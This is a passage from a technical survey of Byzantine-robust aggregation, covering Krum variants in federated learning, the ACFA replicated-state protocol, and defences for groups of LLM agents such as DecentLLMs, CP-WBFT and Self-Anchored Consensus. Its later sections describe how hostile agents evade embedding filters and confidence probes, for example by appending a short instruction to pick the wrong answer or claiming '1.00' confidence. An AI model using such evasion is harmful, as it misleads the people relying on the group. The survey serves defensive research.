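*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among two or more servers, at least one of which must be honest. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The servers jointly create a random multiplier r that none of them knows, and each participant multiplies its encrypted update by r. The servers then compute the squared distances between updates under encryption and jointly decrypt the results. Each squared distance comes out multiplied by r², which leaves the order of the Krum scores unchanged, so the rest of Krum can run on unencrypted numbers. The servers also check one another's calculations against commitments from the participants, and an honest server refuses to help decrypt if a check fails.

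A participant knows its own update, so together with a dishonest server it might work out r by division. Kasyap and colleagues guard against this by adding random amounts too small to change the order. But the checks work on one parameter at a time, so the servers see the scaled squared difference in every parameter, whereas ByzSecAgg reveals only the total. When the rule is Krum, the servers also release one participant's update at the end of the round.

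The paper reports speeds up to 100 times those of Prio and 10 times those of ELSA, two earlier systems, but only for a simple limit on the largest value in an update. Krum requires far more communication than this limit with two servers and a small model of 100,000 parameters.

| Participants | Norm limit | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 GB | 0.026 GB | 0.061 GB | 0.11 GB |
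| 50 | 0.005 GB | 0.13 GB | 0.82 GB | 3.2 GB |
| 100 | 0.005 GB | 0.26 GB | 2.3 GB | 13.0 GB |
| 200 | 0.005 GB | 0.53 GB | 5.9 GB | 26.2 GB |

Up to 100 participants, Krum's overhead grows with the number of pairs of participants. If that continued, it would be about 52 GB for 200 participants, so the last figure may be too low. In the accuracy tests, Krum and the other rules lost little even when 40% of the participants were hostile. But those tests used only two attacks, a backdoor and the attack Fang and colleagues designed for the trimmed mean, and did not include the attack designed for Krum.

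### Private mixing with far fewer numbers

Multi-Krum on hidden updates is still weak when participants' data differ. Egger and Bitar address this by adding nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with a blend of its neighbours. The server first obtains the distances between updates and finds each one's nearest neighbours. It then gets the blends through private information retrieval, a technique for fetching data without revealing which data is wanted, so the participants don't learn who is near whom. The participants add a random vector that the server doesn't know, which prevents it from seeing any partial sums. They then take fresh shares of the blends, and the server runs Krum or multi-Krum on the distances between the blends. Mixing makes Krum safer to use because its output is now a blend of n − f updates.

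The scheme needs n to exceed both 3f and 2(z + f), where z is the number of participants who may pool what they see. The server must not collude with any participant, since every participant knows the random vectors. ByzSecAgg tolerates such collusion up to a limit.

The tests used a simple classifier for handwritten digits, with the data divided very unevenly among 40 participants, ten of them hostile. The table gives the highest accuracy reached, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

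| Method | A Little Is Enough | Fall of Empires | Reversed signs | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 74.0 | 23.5 | 45.5 | 62.1 |
| Multi-Krum, as in ByzSecAgg | 86.1 | 45.5 | 52.8 | 87.1 |
| Multi-Krum with mixing | 86.9 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 89.3 |
| Multi-Krum with mixing, zero-order | 89.2 | 54.9 | 60.8 | 90.0 |

Mixing helps most against the two attacks that reverse the gradient, although 60% is still poor for this task. It also requires a lot of communication, which grows for each participant with n² times the size of an update, compared with n times for BREA.

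The zero-order method in the last row shrinks the update instead. All participants use the same few random directions. For each direction z, a participant measures its loss F slightly ahead of the current parameters w and slightly behind them, and computes

d · [F(w + μz) − F(w − μz)] / (2μ)

where μ is a small step and d is the number of parameters. This one number estimates the slope in that direction, scaled up by d, and anyone who knows z can turn it back into a full-length vector. With 64 directions instead of 7,840 parameters, the digit test needed about 120 times fewer numbers and lost accuracy clearly under only one of the four attacks. When Egger and Bitar fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, five directions per round were enough, a reduction of 71 million times. That run had 15 participants and took 20,000 rounds, and it adjusted a model that somebody had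 already trained. It does not show that five numbers per round would be enough to train a large model from scratch.

### Open training networks

No deployment of Krum or multi-Krum appears to be documented. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in practice, and named Gboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank as users of federated learning. Companies do not always publish their defences, so this is weak evidence about what they run today. Operators of open training networks, which anyone can join, publish more about their methods and have more reason to worry about attackers.

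The estimate of 0.01% does not apply to open networks. It is based on the cost of breaking into other people's phones, whereas members of an open network own their machines and can send whatever they like. In the 330-node Agora run, a single hostile node would have been 0.3% of the total.

Earlier projects avoided the problem by admitting only vetted contributors. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* describes training a 1.2-billion-parameter model in what may have been the first language-model training run without such vetting. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, pays participants according to the quality of their contributions, so an attacker gives up income as well as paying for hardware.

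Lidin and colleagues later used the same system to train Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with participants joining and leaving freely. The run's main safeguards, a test of whether a contribution lowers the loss and a limit on its length, resemble FLTrust and norm limits more than Krum, and neither requires an estimate of f. A Sybil attacker can still submit many contributions, but each must pass the test, and agreement among them does not help them as it would under Krum.

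Agora, by Avraham and colleagues, relies on checking each machine's software when it joins. It also splits the model among the nodes so that no participant ever holds all of it, which would make Krum harder to use because Krum can compare only contributions to the same part of the model. If 330 nodes were divided equally among ten parts, each comparison would involve 33 nodes. Sixteen hostile nodes in one part would then exceed Krum's limit there, although they would make up less than 5% of the network.

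## ACFA (2026): multi-Krum on replicated state without a coordinator

Krum normally runs on one server, or on a few servers that check one another, and the participants have to accept the result. In a July 2026 preprint, independent researcher Ryan Gillespie described ACFA (Accountable Consensus-Free Aggregation), which removes the server. Each participant acts as a replica, a machine with its own copy of the shared state. It collects everyone's contributions, runs multi-Krum on them and should get the same output as every other replica, bit for bit. The replicas pass contributions on to one another, but they never vote or elect a leader.

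### Why separate machines get different answers

To maintain a plain average, a replica only needs to store the sum and the count. It updates both when a contribution arrives and can then delete the contribution. With multi-Krum, the replica has to keep the contributions, because each score depends on all of them and a new arrival can change which of the old ones are selected.

Every replica has to store all the contributions and score them together, because running multi-Krum in stages can select a different subset from running it once. Gillespie calls this property non-foldability and confirms it on six random vectors. For example, suppose that f = 1 and that m = n − f − 2, as in ACFA. The contributions 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 5.0 and 5.1 arrive first, and multi-Krum selects 1.0 and 1.1. Then 5.2 and 5.3 arrive. From all seven contributions, multi-Krum selects 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, whose average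 is 5.15. A replica that kept only its earlier selection cannot reach this answer, because it has already deleted 5.0 and 5.1.

Rounding can also make the replicas diverge. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the total. The error stays tiny in a plain average, but in multi-Krum it can decide which vector takes the last place in the selection. Suppose f = 1, the contributions are −3, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 3, and multi-Krum keeps m = 3 of them. It selects both zeros and either −1 or 1, which tie with a score of 6. A replica whose rounding error gives 1 the lower score outputs 0.33, while one with the opposite error outputs −0.33. Replacing one selected vector with another at distance Δ moves the output by Δ/m, however small the rounding error. Here Δ = 2, so the output moves by two-thirds.

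Equivocation causes disagreement even when the arithmetic is perfect, because the replicas then run multi-Krum on different inputs.

### Data that merges in any order

ACFA makes the replicas' inputs match before it runs multi-Krum. It stores the inputs in conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), data structures that many machines can change at the same time without coordinating. The rule for merging copies of a CRDT is commutative (the order of the two copies does not matter), associative (the grouping of three or more copies does not matter) and idempotent (merging a copy with itself changes nothing).

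Set union has all three properties. If one replica holds {A, B} and another holds {B, C}, both end up with {A, B, C}, no matter how the messages travelled or how often they were repeated. Replicas that have received the same updates are therefore in the same state, a guarantee known as strong eventual consistency.

Averaging in pairs is not associative. Averaging 0 with 4 and the result with 8 gives 5, but averaging 4 with 8 and the result with 0 gives 3. The true mean is 4. Gillespie (2026), in *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging*, tested 26 ways of merging trained models on small arrays. None had all three properties, and only one was associative.

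That earlier paper avoids the problem by using two layers, which ACFA keeps. The first layer collects the contributions by set union, and the second applies the merging rule once to the whole set, in a fixed order. In a simulation with 100 nodes, all of them reached the same result, even when the network started split into ten isolated groups.

The earlier design assumed that all replicas rounded numbers in the same way, and Gillespie tested it on only one type of graphics card. If the outputs differed, all replicas would adopt the result from the node with the lowest identifier, which would make that node a coordinator. The design also had no defence against hostile participants. Its set gave them a slight advantage, because a contribution survived if one participant added it while another was trying to remove it.

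Kleppmann points out in *Making CRDTs Byzantine Fault Tolerant* (2022) that most CRDTs assume every node follows the protocol, so a Byzantine node can leave the replicas permanently inconsistent.

### How ACFA processes a round

A round has five steps:

1. Each participant rounds its vector to multiples of 1/65,536, signs it for the current round and sends it to the others.
2. Each replica adds the contributions it receives to a replicated set. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the content, identifies each one.
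3. If a replica finds two different contributions from one participant for the same round, it combines the two signed messages into a proof of equivocation. It adds the proof to a second set, which can only grow.
4. The replica admits a contribution if the signature is valid, no valid proof names the sender, and the sender has no other contribution in that round.
5. It sorts the admitted contributions by hash and runs multi-Krum on them in integer arithmetic, using the hashes to break ties.

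Integer arithmetic removes the rounding problem because each contributor rounds its own vector once, before signing it. The replicas then compute all the distances and scores exactly, so the order of addition makes no difference. The final division also rounds, but in the same way on every machine.

E4, a related protocol by Gillespie, needs only occasional correction to keep its replicas close together. It gives each participant a degree of trust and outputs a weighted mean, so a small rounding difference changes the output only slightly. Occasional correction would not be enough for multi-Krum, because a rounding difference can change which contributions it selects and make the outputs differ by a large amount at once.

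Gillespie proves that any calculation that uses only the two sets gives the same result on all replicas whose sets match, and acknowledges that this is close to obvious. Gillespie also proves the converse, which is more useful because it shows designers what to avoid. A calculation that always agrees across replicas cannot depend on the order in which messages arrived or on random numbers that a replica generated for itself.

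An early version of ACFA broke this rule by deriving a random seed from everything in the replica's state, including invalid proofs. An attacker could therefore change a replica's output by sending it an invalid proof, even though the admission rule correctly ignored the accusation. Gillespie now derives any seed from the admitted contributions alone.

The consistency guarantee holds for any number of hostile participants, provided that the honest replicas eventually receive the same messages. Classical agreement protocols need a limit on the number of attackers, but they let participants treat a decision as final. An ACFA replica has no way to determine whether more contributions or proofs will arrive, so it cannot treat its result as final.

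### From double-signing to permanent exclusion

Suppose ten replicas, A to J, run ACFA with f = 3. In round 5, J sends a signed vector x to A, B, C and D, then a different signed vector y to the others. At first, every replica admits ten contributions and averages five of them. The outputs may differ because some replicas have used x and others y.

Replica D then passes x on to E, which already has y. Neither vector now meets the admission rule, so E drops both and is left with nine contributions, of which multi-Krum averages four. E also forms a proof from the two signed messages and sends it to the other replicas. Any replica can verify the proof by checking the two signatures, without trusting E or contacting anyone. Nobody can forge such a proof against an honest participant without that participant's signing key.

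Replica A has been offline and has already computed an output that includes x. When the proof reaches A, the admission rule removes x. A reruns multi-Krum and gets the same output as the other replicas. Every replica that holds the proof excludes J from all rounds. This exclusion is permanent because the set of proofs only grows.

*The Blocklace* (Almeida and Shapiro, 2024) described this method of exclusion before ACFA. Participants sign blocks of data that point to earlier blocks by their hashes, and conflicting signatures expose an equivocator without a vote. Gillespie's contribution is to use such proofs to control which vectors enter multi-Krum.

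The proof requires one honest replica to see both x and y. If a network failure separates the two groups completely, each side keeps its own output until the connection returns. Gillespie argues that the replicas then recover, but did not test equivocation combined with a network split.

Every exclusion also reduces the number of contributions. With f = 3, multi-Krum needs at least nine, and nine remain without J. A second exclusion would leave eight, too few for the guarantee. The replicas could lower f by one for each excluded participant, since that participant can no longer attack. After two exclusions, f would be 1 and multi-Krum would need only five contributions.

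The evidence does not show whether a machine acted maliciously or by accident, so an honest machine that crashes, restarts from a backup and signs a slightly different gradient for the same round would also be permanently excluded.

### Proofs that arrive after training has moved on

Recomputing a single round is simple, but each round of training starts from the result of the last. If replica A has used its first output to begin round 6, its next gradient depends on a model that J influenced, and correcting the output of round 5 does not correct that gradient. An attacker could withhold y until the replicas were several rounds ahead, but would lose an identity with each such disruption.

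Brocco (2026), in *Decoupling Trust in Byzantine CRDTs*, warns that in replicated data generally, removing a participant's past updates can invalidate later work that depends on them. This is especially awkward if the participant was honest until an attacker took over its machine. In Brocco's design, replicas can keep updates they have already accepted, and can evaluate individual updates by their content as well as by their sender.

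ACFA takes its list of valid signing keys from outside the system, and one proof bars a key permanently. Brocco (2026), in *A Dual-CRDT Architecture for Decentralized Trust Governance and Evolution*, describes a more flexible design that stores the rules about whom to trust as replicated data, so participants can revise them as members join, leave or change keys. Brocco presents this as an initial exploration.

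Gillespie's guarantee covers one round at a time and leaves a separate mechanism, such as a timeout, to decide when a round is over. That decision affects the value of the output, although according to the preprint it would settle only the timing. If a contribution reaches one replica just before the deadline and another just after it, the two would close the round with different sets of contributions. To prevent this, the replicas would have to agree on which contributions the round contains, which brings back much of the coordination ACFA avoids.

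### What the tests covered

The prototype has ten nodes, three of them hostile, and vectors of 200 parameters. All the nodes run in one program on one machine, and the program delivers their messages late, twice or out of order. In most of the tests, two replicas count as agreeing only if the 32-byte hashes of their outputs are identical.

ACFA passed all 16 main checks, which cover shuffled messages, duplicate contributions, late and invalid proofs, and a network that splits into three parts and reconnects. Six of the checks were expected to produce a difference. Three of those six removed one safeguard each, by breaking ties in order of arrival, using locally generated random numbers or using ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The outputs stopped matching every time. With floating-point arithmetic, changing the order of addition altered 39 of the 45 distances between the ten vectors. This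 is good evidence that the design needs all three safeguards.

A larger test ran 50 rounds on seven replicas under 30 message schedules, and every output matched. Using integers should also make outputs match across different kinds of processor, but Gillespie had not tested this.

### Rounding and the selection

ACFA's replicas all use the same rounded vectors, so they agree with one another even if rounding changes the selection. Gillespie was concerned with whether rounding changes which vectors multi-Krum selects. In all 1,600 test configurations, multi-Krum selected the same vectors from the rounded numbers as from the originals, even when the last selected score and the first rejected one were only about 0.00001 apart.

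A formula gives a gap that is always large enough. Let g be the gap between those two scores, n the number of admitted contributions, d the number of parameters, δ the rounding step of 1/65,536, and L the largest sum of absolute differences between any two contributions. Rounding cannot change the selection if

g > 2(n − f − 2)(2δL + dδ²)

For ten contributions of 200 parameters with f = 3, if every pair differs by an average of 1 per parameter, the gap must exceed 0.061, while the scores are at least 1,000. Between 95.5% and 100% of the test cases met the condition, depending on the type of configuration.

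Gillespie calls this condition "the real open problem" for ACFA's robustness, because an attacker who sees the honest vectors could try to create a near-tie. However, a guarantee for multi-Krum can apply directly to the rounded vectors. After rounding, honest vectors are still independent draws with almost the same mean and variance, and the guarantee already allows an attacker's vector to be anything. Rounding therefore adds only a small error to the guarantee, whether or not it changes the selection. Gillespie also mentions the more practical concern that gradient values far below 1/65,536 become zero.

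### Whether the average inherits Krum's bound

The replicas can agree on a bad output, so Gillespie relies on the 2017 theorem by Blanchard and colleagues for the output's quality. In the preprint, Gillespie applies the theorem to each selected vector and therefore to their average.

But the theorem covers only Krum's single winner, and a vector selected after the winner can have a higher score than an honest one. If the attackers in the seven-number example send 1.14 and 10, multi-Krum with m = 3 selects 1.14 in third place with a score of 0.0468, although the honest 1.0 scores only 0.0321.

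Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for averaging several vectors, but they selected the vectors differently from ACFA. In their procedure, the server runs Krum, removes the winner and runs Krum again on the rest, until it has m vectors. This requires n − m > 2f + 2, so with ten contributions and f = 3 it allows only m = 1, whereas ACFA uses m = 5. They also mentioned the method ACFA uses, which takes the m vectors with the lowest scores from a single run, and wrote that proving its resilience "remains open".

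Later work supplies the missing guarantee. *Supplementary proofs* and El-Mhamdi and colleagues address ACFA's exact choice of m, although their proof needs the correction described earlier. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a worst-case bound for a version that counts one more neighbour. The argument of Bareilles and colleagues, adapted to ACFA's neighbour count, limits the squared error to about 13.6 times the honest variance for ten contributions and f = 3. Gillespie is therefore right that the average has a guarantee, but proving it requires a different theorem from the one the preprint cites.

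The guarantee is also weak at this size. The squared error may be up to 13.6 times the variance, so the output may be 3.7 times as far from the honest mean as a typical honest vector. The 2017 theorem would require honest noise below 11% of the gradient's length.

### Plausible poison

One of Gillespie's tests seems to show that attackers can rarely get a vector selected. In each of 300 trials, three attackers saw the honest vectors, then tried 400 candidates and submitted the one with the lowest Krum score. Multi-Krum selected none of the 900 vectors they submitted.

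The test was a response to a flaw in an earlier version of ACFA. That version compared the vectors on only some of their parameters, so the last sender could search for a vector that did well on that subset. Comparing all the parameters stopped this search, but an attacker who knows the honest vectors does not need to search. Gillespie showed this by testing the one-coordinate attack from *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*.

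Suppose the three attackers send identical vectors that differ from the honest mean by one standard deviation σ in every parameter. The distance calculation used earlier for A Little Is Enough then gives each hostile vector a score of about 5.6dσ² and each honest vector about 9.6dσ², where d is the number of parameters. ACFA would include all three hostile vectors in the five it selects, which would shift every parameter of the output by about 0.6σ. A plain average of the ten contributions would shift by only 0.3σ.

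Gillespie reports that ACFA does not filter out small shifts like these, and does not claim that it stops them. The equivocation proofs do not help, because an attacker who signs one plausible but harmful vector per round never produces conflicting signatures. Such an attacker can continue throughout training, whereas an equivocator loses its identity after one offence.

### How far to trust the results

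All the evidence for ACFA comes from its designer, Gillespie, who is the preprint's only author. When the preprint appeared, the code was available only on request, though Gillespie promised to release it on publication. The tests did not measure speed or network traffic. One small training task reached 98.5% accuracy with both rounded and unrounded numbers, but Gillespie ran it only once.

Gillespie also has a stake in the approach. A UK patent application covers the two-layer design that ACFA extends, and a second covers E4. crdt-merge's *Dataset Merge*, a web page for the software built on this work, lists both applications and a licence that changes to the open-source Apache 2.0 in March 2028. Readers can check the consistency proof for themselves, but the test results need independent replication.

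### Gossip methods that accept approximate agreement

Many decentralised training methods do not require identical models. In gossip averaging, each node repeatedly averages its model with those of its neighbours. Suppose three nodes in a line hold 0, 4 and 8, and only the middle node is connected to both others. After one exchange they hold 2, 4 and 6, and after another 3, 4 and 5. The gap between the ends halves each time but never reaches zero, and in real training each new gradient makes the models diverge again. In Gillespie's comparison, gossip averaging left replicas up to about 0.09 apart in a single parameter, while ACFA's outputs were identical.

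Hostile neighbours make this harder, because each node has to filter a different collection of models. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2023) identifies the resulting disagreement between honest nodes as a separate problem. In its method, a node repeatedly discards the most outlying model it has received, then averages the rest. In BALANCE, the method presented in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), each node accepts only the neighbours' models that are similar enough to its own. Both papers prove that training converges, but not that the nodes end up with the same model. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) analyses when robust gossip breaks down.

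For ordinary training, approximate agreement is probably enough, since gradients are noisy. It also needs much less communication and computation, because a gossip node handles only its neighbours' models, while an ACFA replica has to receive every contribution and compare every pair. At four bytes per parameter, 100 contributions to a model with a billion parameters amount to 400 gigabytes for each replica in each round. Exact agreement is more useful when participants need to audit the result, because any two of them can check that their outputs match by comparing hashes.

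### Krum on a blockchain

Nodes can also reach exact agreement through a blockchain. Its consensus protocol fixes a shared list of records, so every node can apply Krum to the same list. *Krum Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) combines Krum with a blockchain to defend federated learning against attacks.

With the consensus protocol, a recorded block can define exactly which contributions belong to a round, which ACFA leaves open, but the participants have to wait for the protocol and accept its limit on the number of attackers. An ACFA replica can compute a result at any time, even while cut off from the others, but may have to revise it later.

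Some blockchains already punish participants on the same evidence that ACFA uses, two conflicting messages signed with one key. Neither design changes how multi-Krum treats a hostile vector that looks plausible. Once a blockchain records such a vector, or an ACFA replica admits it, every honest participant will include it in the same wrong average.

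## Language-model agents that combine answers

An agent built on a large language model (LLM) can answer a question, draft a plan or mark another agent's work. A group of agents often does better than one, but a hostile or faulty member can mislead the rest. In such a group, each contribution is a piece of text, and the shared state is the group's final answer. Researchers have applied Byzantine-robust methods to these groups since at least 2024, but mostly to votes on answers or to the scores given to answers, because Krum is poorly suited to text.

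### Why Krum does not carry over to text

Krum requires distances between contributions. To compare texts this way, a trained model can convert each one into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. A server could then run Krum on the embeddings and output the text with the lowest score, but Krum's guarantee would no longer apply.

The guarantee assumes that contributions close to the honest ones do little harm. A gradient close to the honest ones moves the model in nearly the same direction, so it does limited damage in one round. Text answers can be similar in wording but very different in effect. For example, "take 50 mg twice a day" and "take 500 mg twice a day" are almost the same text, but following the wrong one could put a patient in hospital. Multi-Krum also averages the contributions it selects, and the average of several embeddings does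 not correspond to any particular text.

Krum's theorem also requires honest gradients to scatter around the true gradient, but answers have no equivalent centre. Honest agents may give different answers that are all acceptable. They may also make the same mistake because they share a misconception, and their wrong answers are then each other's nearest neighbours. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that an honest agent can also be an outlier because it saw information that the others did not.

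Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, measured how widely honest answers vary when agents give verdicts on claims and explain their reasoning. The attackers gave the same verdict as most honest agents but corrupted the reasoning. Half of the honest embeddings lay more than 0.53 radians from their centre, and a tenth lay more than 0.99 radians away. The attacks typically lay 0.58 to 0.85 radians away. A filter with a radius of 0.65 radians accepted 90% of the subtler attacks while rejecting more than a tenth of the honest answers. Xu and colleagues compare this to A Little Is Enough, in which attackers hide inside honest variation.

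A simpler filter that compared the wording of the answers caught 38% to 80% of attacks, while the embedding filter caught at most 8%, when both were set to reject 5% of honest answers. A stricter output format also helped, because it made the spread of honest answers twenty times smaller without bringing the attacks any closer to them. But a strict format makes answers more like choices from a list, for which a vote may be enough. Xu and colleagues prove that, for the same guarantee, their protocol for certifying agreement in meaning cannot settle any question that a certified majority vote would leave open.

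Voting is also vulnerable to attack. Xu and colleagues found that two attackers could overturn the majority in their protocol when eight honest agents split five to three. The attackers joined the minority to force a tie, and the published tie-breaking rule then chose the minority's verdict.

*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) describes other ways attackers can keep their messages close to honest ones, such as agreeing at length and then adding a short instruction to choose the wrong answer.

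No published experiment appears to run Krum itself on embeddings of agents' answers, and none of the systems described below applies it to agents' shared memory. The closest work uses the geometric median.

### The geometric median

The geometric median of the contributions x₁, …, xₙ is the point z that minimises

‖z − x₁‖ + ‖z − x₂‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the contributions. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median. Every contribution pulls equally hard, however far away it is, and the geometric median is where the pulls cancel out. Minimising the sum of squared distances would instead give the plain average, which a single attacker can control because each contribution's pull then grows with its distance.

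Suppose four evaluators mark an answer out of 20 for accuracy and for logic. Three honest evaluators give (16, 16), (14, 10) and (10, 14), and a hostile one gives (0, 0). The geometric median is (12, 12), because (16, 16) and (0, 0) lie in opposite directions from that point, and so do the other two. The plain average is (10, 10), which is farther from the honest evaluators' average of about (13.3, 13.3). If the hostile evaluator gave (8, 8) instead, the geometric median would not move, because (8, 8) lies in the same direction from it as (0, 0).

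*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) gives a short proof that the geometric median's distance from the honest average is at most

2(n − f)/(n − 2f)

times the average distance of the honest contributions from that same point. By definition, the geometric median's total distance to all contributions is no greater than the honest average's. Moving far from the honest average adds distance to each of the n − f honest contributions and can save distance to only f hostile ones, so the minimum cannot be far away.

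Squaring the formula gives an upper bound on the robustness coefficient κ*. With 100 contributors and f = 10, the bound is 5.06, compared with 6.56 for Krum and 2.62 for multi-Krum. At f = 40, the bound is 36, about twice Krum's.

The geometric median needs an honest majority, which is demanding in small groups. *RoPoLL* (2026), which uses it to combine the scores of LLM judges, notes that a panel of three can withstand one corrupted judge but not two. *RAGSentinel* (2026) applies the geometric median to the embeddings of passages that a model retrieves before answering. If two of ten passages are poisoned, the median's distance from the average of the sound passages is at most 1.67 times the greatest distance between any two sound passages. This limits how far attackers can move the median, but a false passage can still lie near it.

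### DecentLLMs: scoring the answers

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, avoid comparing texts. Their system, DecentLLMs, has agents called workers that answer the question and others called evaluators that mark the answers. A round has four steps:

1. Each worker answers independently and sends its answer to every evaluator.
2. Each evaluator gives each answer five marks from 0 to 20, for avoiding factual contradictions, invented facts, departures from the instructions, departures from the context and faulty logic.
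3. The evaluators exchange their marks, and each one computes the geometric median of the marks for every answer.
4. The answer with the highest resulting score wins.

Jo and Park's system uses a Byzantine broadcast protocol to prevent workers and evaluators from sending different messages to different recipients. The system has no leader, but it needs an honest majority in each group. Jo and Park chose the geometric median over Krum and Bulyan because it tolerates more attackers.

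On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly. Jo and Park report 64 for a method in which two-thirds of the agents must accept a leader's answer, and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. They did not run either method, but assumed that the leader's answer would rank about a third of the way down in the first and halfway down in the second, which means fourth and fifth place among nine workers. The comparison therefore shows that higher-ranked answers were more often correct, but not that DecentLLMs outperforms a working version of either method. Jo and Park also did not test the obvious alternative of choosing the workers' most common answer.

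The evaluators included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the largest worker had 27 billion parameters. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from stronger models marking the work of weaker ones.

Jo and Park publish the marks for one question. Eight evaluators were honest, and a ninth gave 0 to every honest worker and 100 to the hostile one. The table shows the marks, out of 100, for four of the ten answers.

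| Worker | Correct | Honest marks | Average of all nine | DecentLLMs score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | yes | 66 to 100 | 78.9 | 88.2 |
| 8 | no | 49 to 100 | 71.4 | 83.0 |
| 3 | yes | 19 to 100 | 53.3 | 55.6 |
| 9 (hostile) | no | 0 to 39 | 31.2 | 28.5 |

The plain average also chooses worker 7, so one hostile evaluator is too few to show the benefit of the geometric median. When Jo and Park increased the number of hostile evaluators, DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer with six but chose the hostile worker's with seven. If the extra evaluators voted like the first, plain averaging would have worked with up to five. With six, the hostile answer would have 781 points in total and worker 7 only 710. The geometric median therefore let the system tolerate just one more attacker. Averaging does relatively well here because marks must be between 0 and 100, whereas a hostile gradient can be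 any length.

Jo and Park say that seven attackers exceed the geometric median's limit, but seven of 15 evaluators is a minority, which their own formula for the geometric median allows. The likelier explanation is that the guarantee gives almost no protection when nearly half the evaluators are attackers. For n = 15 and f = 7, the error may be 16 times the average distance between honest marks and their mean. The ordinary median of the total marks would have done better, giving 66 to workers 6 and 7, who were both correct, and 39 to the hostile worker.

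The honest evaluators were also unreliable, ranking worker 8's wrong answer above two correct ones. The hostile workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, which made their answers easy to mark down. Jo and Park acknowledge that hostile evaluators could have more influence if honest marks varied widely and a hostile answer looked good.

### CP-WBFT: trusting the most confident agent

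Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, use confidence instead of marks. Their method, CP-WBFT, first measures each agent's confidence in its own answer. Each agent then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The system chooses the answer with the highest average confidence among its supporters, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

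In the paper's example, seven agents are asked how much David saves at a carnival by buying a $30 bracelet that covers all nine rides instead of buying tickets. Each ride takes two tickets at $2 each, so the tickets would cost $36 and the correct answer is 6. Six of the agents answer 18, which a majority vote would choose. CP-WBFT chooses 6 because the one correct agent has a confidence of 0.656 and the others have 0.005.

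Zheng and colleagues measure confidence with two probes. The prompt-level probe asks the agent to state a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The hidden-level probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. A small classifier, trained on correct and incorrect answers, turns these activations into a probability that the answer is right.

The tests used seven agents, six of them labelled Byzantine. When every agent could communicate with every other, the hidden-level probe raised the agents' accuracy from 14% to 100%, both on school mathematics and on judging whether requests were safe to answer. With the prompt-level probe, final accuracy was 90% on the mathematics and 30% on the safety judgements.

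These results do not show that CP-WBFT can handle agents that lie, because the "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that followed the protocol, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini. Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers picked because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong. The initial 14% in the hidden-level tests is one agent in seven, which suggests that only the stronger model was right. A probe that only recognised which model had answered could therefore have scored 100% too. On test data, the hidden-level probe classified 84% to 95% of answers correctly.

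Zheng and colleagues say their method tolerates far more Byzantine participants than the classical limit of one-third. But that limit applies to participants who may send anything, while their agents made ordinary mistakes.

An attacker can fake the prompt-level probe by writing "1.00" beside its answer, and every neighbour with lower confidence would then adopt that answer. The hidden-level probe is harder to fake if a trusted operator runs all the models and reads their activations. But if participants run their own models, they can report any number. Even a trusted operator may not catch a model that lies on purpose, because the classifier has learned to recognise honest mistakes. The published tests do not include such a model.

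### W-MSR: filtering numbers from neighbours

Self-Anchored Consensus, or SAC, ignores confidence reported by other agents. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapted it from W-MSR, a rule that LeBlanc and colleagues published in 2013. Like the gossip methods in the previous section, W-MSR works with numbers and lets each node communicate only with its neighbours. It assumes that no honest node has more than F hostile neighbours. In each round, a node does the following:

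1. Of the neighbours' values above its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
2. Of the values below its own, it discards the F smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose a node holds 5, its neighbours send 1, 4, 6, 7 and 100, and F = 1. The node discards 1 and 100, then averages the rest with its own value to get 5.5. A value from a hostile neighbour can pass this filter only if it lies within the range of the honest values, including the node's own.

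If nodes discard too many values, the network may split into groups that no longer influence each other. Suppose eight nodes form two groups of four, with each node linked to every other node in its own group but to only one in the other group. If F = 1, every node may discard the value from its only outside neighbour, so one group could settle on 0 and the other on 10.

The condition that prevents this is called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of nodes that don't overlap, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group. The network of eight nodes is only 1-robust.

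Removing up to k incoming links from every node in an r-robust network lowers r by at most k. Information can still spread from at least one node to all the others if r remains at least 1. W-MSR can discard 2F values per node, so a (2F + 1)-robust network is enough. SAC discards at most F, so it needs only an (F + 1)-robust network. Seven fully connected agents form a 4-robust network, which allows F = 3 for SAC but only F = 1 for W-MSR under this condition.

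### Self-Anchored Consensus: judging messages on receipt

In SAC, each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats these steps, six times in the experiments:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
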